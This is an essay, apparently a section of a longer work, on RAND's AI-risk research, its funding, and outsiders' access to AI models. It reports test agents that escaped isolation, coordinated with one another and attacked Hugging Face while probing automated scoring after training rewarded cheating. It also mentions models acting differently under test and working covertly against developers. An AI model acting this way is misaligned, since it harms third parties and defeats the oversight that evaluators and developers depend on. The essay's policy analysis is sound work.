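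This forecast allowed the researchers to set aside the systems that people fear most. A planner who protects power stations may reasonably start with existing technology, but if the forecast is wrong, the plans will address the wrong danger. RAND's later publications do not rely on the forecast. In a collection RAND published in September 2025, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicted that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable tasks done on a computer.

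Forecasts vary widely, which is one reason to ask who does the research as well as who pays for it. In March 2024 RAND published a discussion among five of its experts about whether AI posed an existential risk. Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra said no, Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott said yes, and Edward Geist was not sure.

They disagreed partly about what the word "existential" means. Boudreaux applied it to a future in which people survive but no longer engage in meaningful human activity. The definition in the 2022 Act requires extinction, so it would exclude that future. Alstott worried that AI could give more people the knowledge to bring back smallpox, and that AI systems might eventually do harm on their own. Kalra trusted in human resilience and was more worried about climate change, nuclear war and inequality, which she thought AI could make worse.

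Kalra was one of the two researchers on the AI part of the assessment for Homeland Security, while Boudreaux worked on themes common to all six risks. The assessment describes AI mainly as something that worsens other dangers, which is close to Kalra's view, but it also includes human disempowerment, which is closer to Boudreaux's. The choice of staff may have influenced the emphasis without any pressure from the department.

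### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, and his colleagues published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. They concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely routes and pandemics were a greater threat. They advised stronger safety measures and planning rather than a halt to AI research.

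In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer was open that he started out seeing pandemics and nuclear war as "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". That does not make his conclusion wrong, and he did examine the worst outcome rather than a milder one.

Killing everyone is hard because even a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave about 800,000 survivors, probably enough for the species to continue. But if a second disaster killed 99.99 percent of those survivors, only about 80 people would be left. The argument that humanity is hard to wipe out is therefore much stronger for a single disaster than for an enemy that can keep trying.

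The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI in control of the world would not need one perfect weapon. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a pretext. It would also have no need to hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never get it back.

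This objection assumes the hardest step, which is that an AI gains control of the world and keeps it. But it raises a question that comparing diseases and bombs cannot answer. The two sides disagree less about how many people a pandemic would kill than about whether the survivors could still fight back.

### Five problems instead of one

Other researchers at RAND have treated extinction as only one part of the problem. In 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper on five hard problems that AGI would create for national security. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) lists them:

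- "wonder weapons", such as a missile defense that cancels out another country's nuclear deterrent
- large shifts in economic, military or political power
- people without expertise who become able to develop weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that act as agents in their own right
- instability between countries while they compete to build AGI

Mitre and Predd did not forecast when or whether AGI would arrive. In an interview published as RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre said its consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing now. He thought a sensible strategy should not "over-optimize" for any one of the five problems.

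He gave two examples. A government program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI quickly might keep the United States ahead but lead China to race. A moratorium on development might prevent an AI from escaping control but let another country get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon. RAND's early bombing study had over-optimized in this way, so the advice has some historical support. But this approach does not establish how much weight each problem deserves. If losing control of AI would be far worse than falling behind, treating the two as risks to balance could lead to the wrong decision.

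The RAND paper on China applied the list to the United States and China. It found that both had incentives to cooperate against weapons made by non-experts and AI systems that act on their own, because neither country could manage these dangers alone. The authors expected wonder weapons to lead to competition and possibly conflict, although fear of an unwanted war might encourage some restraint. They thought the two countries could build on their leaders' modest agreement in November 2024 that humans should make the decisions about using nuclear weapons.

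### Is racing dangerous?

RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, asked outside experts and one RAND researcher how a race to AGI would affect international security. The resulting publication, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), contains several incompatible answers.

Sarah Kreps argued that the most dangerous time would be a long period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Brundage thought speed itself was the danger, because competitors already cut corners on safety and security, and doing so would cause more damage as the systems became more capable.

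The political scientist James Fearon thought people might be overstating the worst effects of AGI on war between great powers. A country planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons could not test the attack in advance, and the enemy could use decoys or deliver its weapons in other ways. Fearon was more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller of RAND added that a government might attack a rival because it wrongly believed the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

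RAND has also published a mathematical model of the race, in which each country decides whether to accelerate by weighing the benefits it expects from being first against the risks it perceives. An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive this decision can be to the perceived risk.

Suppose being first is worth 100 to each of two countries. If only one accelerates, it is certain to be first. If both or neither accelerate, each has an even chance. Each country that accelerates adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would be worth −400 to each country.

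| | The other country holds back | The other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | −40 |
| Accelerate | 60 | −30 |

The numbers are the average result for the country making the choice. It does better by accelerating, whatever the other country does. But the other country reasons the same way, so both accelerate and each ends up with −30, when each could have had 50 if both had held back.

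If both governments instead believe that the disaster would cost 600, accelerating alone is worth 40, which is less than 50, and accelerating alongside the other country is worth −70, which is less than the −60 from holding back. Both countries therefore hold back. The decision changes when the perceived cost passes 500, so research that changes what leaders believe about the disaster could change whether they race. But Willis and colleagues found little evidence about the disaster's size or probability.

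Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy is meant to work even if these numbers remain uncertain. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview about their paper, Mueller said they were not particularly committed to one definition of AGI, because most of their argument would apply to any similarly capable AI. They were concerned that governments might act on exaggerated fears or on the belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world. Their advice to prepare for a range of outcomes would be useful in many of these cases, but less so if the main danger came from a country's own AI, since being able to absorb a rival's attack does not keep that AI under control.

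### Who paid for the work on AGI?

Kreps and colleagues' collection belongs to RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which RAND started on its own and funds with gifts and income from operations. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* has a similar funding statement. Its author argues that the United States should stop treating AGI as a finish line and work on spreading AI use across the country.

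RAND also paid for two sets of crisis games. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes the first set, 26 games about economic disruption held between April 2025 and May 2026. Each game usually had ten to sixteen players, including former officials and business leaders, who spent two hours working through an imagined crisis. In nearly every game, players worried that AGI could put people out of work faster than retraining or unemployment programs could respond.

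The societal warfare volume of RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers seven further games in which China exploited Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, and then attacked AI facilities. The players struggled to work out in time who was responsible, because protest, foreign propaganda and sabotage were hard to tell apart.

The table compares four of the studies, using their own statements about who paid.

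| Study | Who paid | Question | Worst outcome considered | Main finding | Anything the payer might dislike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Department of Homeland Security | How serious are six global risks? | Human extinction | The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is deeply uncertain | Little, apart from the cost of more research |
| Kreps and colleagues, 2025 | RAND's operating income and named donors | How would a race to AGI affect international security? | War between major powers, or catastrophic accidents and misuse | The authors disagree about whether speed is dangerous | Possibly Kreps's case for a faster race, if a donor wants AI to slow down |
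| RAND, economic games, 2025–2026 | RAND's own resources | What would leaders need in an economic crisis caused by AGI? | Collapse of economic stability, public legitimacy and control of the technology | Disruption could outpace the government's existing tools | No outside sponsor commissioned it |
| RAND, societal warfare games, 2025–2026 | RAND's own resources | How could an enemy exploit unrest over AI? | Violence and a collapse of public trust | The American response might be inadequate | No outside sponsor commissioned it |

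The games most resemble RAND's 1958 study of civil defense, because in both cases RAND chose a question about what would happen to civilians and paid for the research with money it controlled. RAND describes its "own resources" for the games as operating income, unrestricted gifts and payments from its long-term investment fund. The operating income probably includes fees from government work, as RAND's private money did in the 1950s, so some of it may originally have been public money.

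There is no evidence in either case that the government had refused to pay. The parallel does not cover everything RAND has written about AI, since the Department of Homeland Security paid for RAND's broadest assessment of catastrophe. It also fits the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative less well, because the initiative names donors who have supported it.

### The donors

The Initiative's statement lists gifts made or recommended by eight donors and advisers, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy makes grants in several areas, including "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Matheny allocated the money to the Technology and Security Policy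 Center, which runs the Initiative. Open Philanthropy had already supported RAND in July 2024.

The gift equals about 2.5 percent of the federally funded research that RAND's four FFRDCs carried out in fiscal 2024, so donors have much less financial power over RAND as a whole than the Air Force had in the 1950s. But a gift that is small for RAND can be large for one research center. The funding statements show that philanthropy helps pay for RAND's work on AGI, but not how much each donor gave or what share of the cost philanthropy covers.

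Donors who already fear advanced AI might get research that confirms their fears. RAND says in its statement that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". It says it also screens projects for conflicts of interest and requires disclosure of funding.

The published work gives this answer some support, since an institution trying to please frightened donors would have had reason to publish something else. Kreps argued in the donor-supported collection that a faster race might be safer, and Fearon thought people might be exaggerating some of the worst cases. After RAND began receiving Open Philanthropy's support, it published Vermeer's skeptical study of extinction. In a late 2025 newsletter, RAND also promoted an article by its researchers on six ways AI could cause a major war, and why it probably would not.

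But RAND's assurance covers findings and recommendations, and money can also influence which questions researchers ask. A donor concerned about AGI will pay for research on AGI, and researchers who want to study something else may have to look for other money. Ed Barlow had the same trouble at RAND in 1960. A donor who dislikes the results can also stop giving without asking anyone to change them.

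The government may want to keep the country's lead in AI, while some of RAND's donors want more attention to what could go wrong. This difference could be useful, because RAND can use money from one source to study questions that the other would not support. This works only while RAND has enough money from both, and it does not help with questions that neither wants to ask.

### The option of a pause

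Several of these researchers considered stopping or slowing AI development but did not recommend it. Willis and colleagues listed a pause among the possible measures, Mitre warned that a moratorium could let China get ahead, and Vermeer's team did not think ending research was the right response.

Funding from a government that wants to win does not fully explain this choice, since some of RAND's philanthropic supporters would probably have accepted a recommendation to slow down. Many of RAND's researchers work on national security and think first about what a rival country would do. Mitre, for instance, held several leadership posts at the Pentagon before he came to RAND. The objection about China is also serious, whatever the reasons for raising it.

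RAND's researchers have been more willing to recommend ways of checking on AI companies. The report on the economic games recommended that the government evaluate advanced AI itself instead of relying on what the companies report. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggested disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers. They also advised decision-makers to consider focusing on promising measures that do not need federal involvement. That would allow some progress if Washington did nothing, but would leave out measures that only a national government can enforce.

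In October 2026 Talking Points Memo, a political news site, brought a RAND report with a stronger proposal to a wider audience. The site described the report's approach as "safety-first", meaning that developers would make sure new systems did not endanger people before building or widely releasing them. Public institutions, accountable to the public, would take part in the decisions. The site considered this sensible but hard to carry out, and found many of the report's assumptions about existential risk difficult to follow.

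The article did not name the report. Its mention of coexistence with AI fits *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), in which Predd, Baker and colleagues argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and if competing powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Another candidate is a RAND paper on American strategy for superintelligence, published on 15 September 2026, according to RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*.

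Whichever report it was, the rule that Talking Points Memo described could stop a company from building a system until it had shown that the system was safe, which would amount to a pause on that system.

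## How far does the nuclear precedent carry over to AI?

People who fund research on AI could reasonably draw at least three different conclusions from RAND's record. A patient sponsor may be able to get unwelcome findings from the research it funds, a sponsor's mission may limit what researchers study, or the 1950s may be too different from the present for RAND's experience to be much of a guide. Which conclusion fits AI depends largely on who controls the evidence, and a handful of private companies control it.

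### The case for a patient sponsor

Prasad and Schneider come close to arguing that patience produces results. They call the basing study a triumph in which RAND proved its independence from the Air Force's internal politics, and they attribute much of RAND's early success to steady funding.

Two other studies support their case better than the basing study, which let the Air Force keep its bombers. By their account, the Air Force commissioned RAND to study the Navy's Polaris missile in order to show that it was inferior to bombers for delivering nuclear weapons, but RAND found that the rival service's missile was superior. In 1959 another RAND study challenged the effectiveness of the B-70, the bomber the Air Force wanted to build.

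If this is right, RAND could threaten the Air Force's funding and mission. But Prasad and Schneider cite no document for either study, and the Air Force froze RAND's budget in 1959. They also think nobody can reproduce the conditions of RAND's early success, because the military no longer gives think tanks open-ended funding to beat the Soviet Union. So even they do not expect patience to be enough today.

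### The case that the mission sets the limits

The argument that a sponsor's mission limits research combines points that several writers make separately. A sponsor doesn't need to suppress an answer if researchers never ask the question. Prasad and Schneider quote Alex Abella's history of RAND, in which he wrote that RAND gave its recruits no test of ideological correctness because "none was needed". They already believed in a life-and-death struggle with the Soviet Union.

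Seen this way, even the Polaris finding fell within the mission, since it was about the best way to deliver nuclear weapons. RAND's 1956 report left out Soviet deaths, and RAND itself paid for its 1958 study of shelters. By the same reasoning, a government that wants to lead in AI will get good research on how to lead safely but very little on whether to stop.

The evidence that Air Force sponsorship limited RAND's research is mixed. The Air Force very probably paid for Sidney Winter's study of economic survival, and professors who did not depend on the Air Force shared RAND's views on deterrence. Some limits might therefore have remained under a different sponsor.

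### The case that AI is too different

Many writers argue that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to be useful. Hatz (2025) collected the objections in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Kaushik, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart adds that AI is digital and hard to detect. Other critics note that private companies lead the field, that the technology develops quickly and unpredictably, and that countries do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

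Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and examples of what to avoid, and it shows that leaders once seriously considered radical proposals. Ord, for instance, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against postponing AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive, because even very tight security would leave rivals close behind and researchers with little time. But Zaidi and Dafoe, who also draw on nuclear history, warn that it is a single case and that its record may be biased.

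Hatz sorts the 43 works into four subjects: early attempts at control, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these subjects includes how governments fund research on the danger. In a comparison limited to research funding, AI's many uses matter less, because a government can pay for a study of AI unemployment as easily as a study of bomb shelters. Private ownership of AI matters more, because the owner decides whether researchers can see the evidence.

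### Who can let researchers in?

The Air Force owned the bombers, the bases and much of the intelligence, so it could both pay for RAND's studies and show RAND the evidence. The US government can pay for research on AI catastrophe, but it mostly relies on companies to volunteer access. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop a framework for voluntary access. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers could give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under the order, the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing.

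Outside researchers also have to negotiate. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons through a task.

A harder case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what had happened. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice to clear up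 questions and fill gaps in the data. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and excluded earlier incidents, its own inquiry and its planned fixes. It could remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from a general account of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

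METR said it stood by its conclusions. It also disclosed in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and knew its work might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. METR said this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. RAND's analysts had reason to worry about losing a customer. METR had no customer in this case, but it depended on OpenAI for evidence, which created a similar pressure.

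### From six days to embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with this kind of access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's criteria for independence include owning no shares in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

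OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares all four arrangements. The table lists them alongside METR's other work.

| Evaluator and company | Assignment | One limit |
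|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | The Hugging Face attack | Six days, within dates that OpenAI chose |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October | Risk assessments by a team of six | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
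| METR at OpenAI, announced November | Misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | The first phase covers a single training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behavior | The pilot lasts six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

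Mowshowitz welcomed the program but thought it fell short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

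Apollo did win one useful concession. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Evaluators also depend on what insiders dare to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

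### Would the government want to hear it?

The Air Force had a reason to listen to Wohlstetter, because it could lose its bombers in a Soviet attack. General LeMay still resisted. Prasad and Schneider say he feared that basing the bombers at home would reduce his control over them. Research on losing control of AI may be less welcome, because the danger could come from systems the government is counting on.

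The administration's statements in late 2026 give some grounds for this worry. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has also bristled at anything that might hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition and the stock market. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

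The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the threats the task force is meant to guard against as foreign states, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud, but does not list AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

But the government has not ignored such systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force set a deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors. A committee that will judge whether companies are keeping the accord should meet by the end of January 2027.

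RAND's work on accidental detonation is a closer parallel here than the basing study, because Fred Iklé was warning the Air Force about its own crews and bombs. By his account the Air Force listened, but the remedies were locks and two-man rules, which let it keep every weapon it had. A government might likewise accept a warning about AI if the remedy is a better safeguard, and resist it if the only remedy is to stop. If so, it would fund plenty of research on safeguards and much less on whether they are sufficient.

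AI companies are privately owned, so officials could be more willing to listen to a report that embarrasses OpenAI, since it need not embarrass them. Other parts of government also have different motives. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Democrats will take over Congress in 2027.

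### Three years is too long

The basing study took about three years, and the Air Force was still flying the same bombers at the end of it. AI changes much faster. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that models anyone can download trail the best restricted ones by about six months. If researchers found a dangerous ability in a restricted model and took three years to report it, anyone might have been able to download a model with the same ability for most of that time.

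Testing a model just before release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model that works against its developers could do harm during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor.

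METR published its account about six weeks after the attack ended, so outsiders can work quickly. But the three investigators had more material than they could read and left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

Missiles soon made parts of RAND's solution obsolete too, but Wohlstetter's question about what could still retaliate after an attack stayed useful much longer. AI research probably needs both quick tests of particular models and slower work on questions that will outlast those models. A long contract like RAND's suits the slower work, while the quick tests depend more on access to the models.

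### Disputed routes to catastrophe

By the 1950s physicists knew how a nuclear weapon worked, and RAND could calculate what one would do to a parked bomber. The effects of fire and smoke remained uncertain, so the science of the worst outcome was never settled. With AI, people disagree at a much earlier stage, including about what the incidents of 2026 meant.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who have long criticized environmental predictions of doom, argues that there is little evidence that the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted of their own volition. It attributes the attack to training that rewarded undetected cheating, impossible tasks, nearly unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment. METR's findings fit much of this explanation. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have completed, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how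 the automatic scoring worked. Learned cheating can still be dangerous, however, and the essay accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

### Can anyone estimate the risk from zero events?

Using an accident-free record to calculate an upper limit on the accident rate works badly for AI. The calculation assumes that every trial is alike, but a new model may differ from the last one as much as a sealed-pit bomb did from its predecessors. It also requires counting the trials, and it is unclear whether a trial of AI would be a new model, a training run or a day of use.

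Close calls are more informative, but the risk they imply depends on how often one would become a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies have 80 serious incidents a year. If one in 10,000 would become a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 0.8 percent. If one in 100 would, it is about 55 percent. Weapons engineers could narrow a range like this with tests. AI researchers can run tests too, but models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and nobody can safely let a real incident continue to see how it ends. The count of incidents also depends on what companies notice and report.

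Another approach is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds, with anonymous feedback between them. TechTarget reports that 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk over five years. They gave 18 more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on current trends. Five stayed above 10 percent even with better precautions, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralization of power.

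These figures are less dire than they sound, because the survey used a fairly low threshold for catastrophe. More than a million deaths would count, but so would more than $100 billion in economic losses, which one severe hurricane can cause. Losses of that size fall far short of setting back civilization, the standard in the 2022 Act.

The percentages also can't be combined into an overall probability without knowing how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85 percent. If they always occurred together, it would be 10 percent. The actual figure could be anywhere in between, because one cause, such as reckless competition between companies, could contribute to several of the risks.

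Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press. The Breakthrough Journal essay argues against relying on such figures and favors examining the routes to disaster and the assumptions behind them. It applies this approach to RAND's 2025 study of extinction. According to the essay, RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few warheads, but thought an AI might secretly make enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. The essay raises a good objection, which doesn't depend on a probability estimate, when it asks why an AI that could take over so much industry could not also build warheads.

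Casper and his colleagues at Harvard also studied possible routes to disaster. They wrote a "pre-mortem", in which researchers imagine that a disaster has happened and ask how it came about. They imagined an AI-assisted terrorist attack that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They thought the AI involved would probably be a poorly protected commercial model or one that anyone can download and modify.

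Iklé made the same kind of argument with his lone airman. But a list of routes to catastrophe leaves out any that nobody has imagined, and it doesn't show how much a government should spend on preventing each. Numerical estimates can help a government decide how much to spend if researchers publish the assumptions behind them. The survey is better evidence of what worries experts than of how likely a catastrophe is.

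### What might protect the research?

Discretionary money would help researchers choose their own questions, as it did for RAND's studies of civil defense and AGI, but it would not give them access to OpenAI. Fixing the amount by contract for several years would make it harder for a sponsor to cut the money quietly.

Having several sponsors makes it easier to survive the anger of one, but each additional sponsor is another party to offend. When RAND began working for New York City, Prasad and Schneider write, it found that fewer than 5 percent of police officers charged with a crime or with abusing a citizen received more than a reprimand. Somebody leaked the findings to the *New York Times*, many officers came to see RAND as the mayor's mouthpiece, and pressure from police unions forced RAND to retract its proposed reforms. RAND became more cautious about what it published. For research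 on AI, several sponsors would help most if they had different interests, as a government and a foundation might. They would help less if they were all companies that disliked the same findings, even if those companies competed with one another.

When Wohlstetter went over LeMay's head, the officials he approached accepted his recommendations in full, according to Prasad and Schneider. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give outside evaluators a similar route to higher officials. They would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of certain kinds, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That rule would suit an emergency, but it would not have covered RAND's warning about attacks that might come years later. A president who does not want to slow AI may also be no more receptive than the officials below him,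 so researchers would need a route to Congress as well.

Guaranteed access to data would address the biggest difference from the 1950s. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires researchers to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR did not have all of this access during its six days at OpenAI.

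Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. MeriTalk reports that the agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

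This would give officials a right they now lack, but it might come too late to catch problems that arise during development. It might also keep the evidence secret. Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Independent researchers could then have only public information to work with, as P. M. S. Blackett did in the 1950s.

Outside replication would let other researchers check a finding instead of trusting whoever had access. OpenAI's new program makes this difficult because its four evaluators have different assignments. Together they will examine more issues, but if one misses something, no other evaluator is assigned to look for it. A company could fix this fairly cheaply by giving two evaluators the same models, transcripts and question, and letting each publish before seeing the other's answer.
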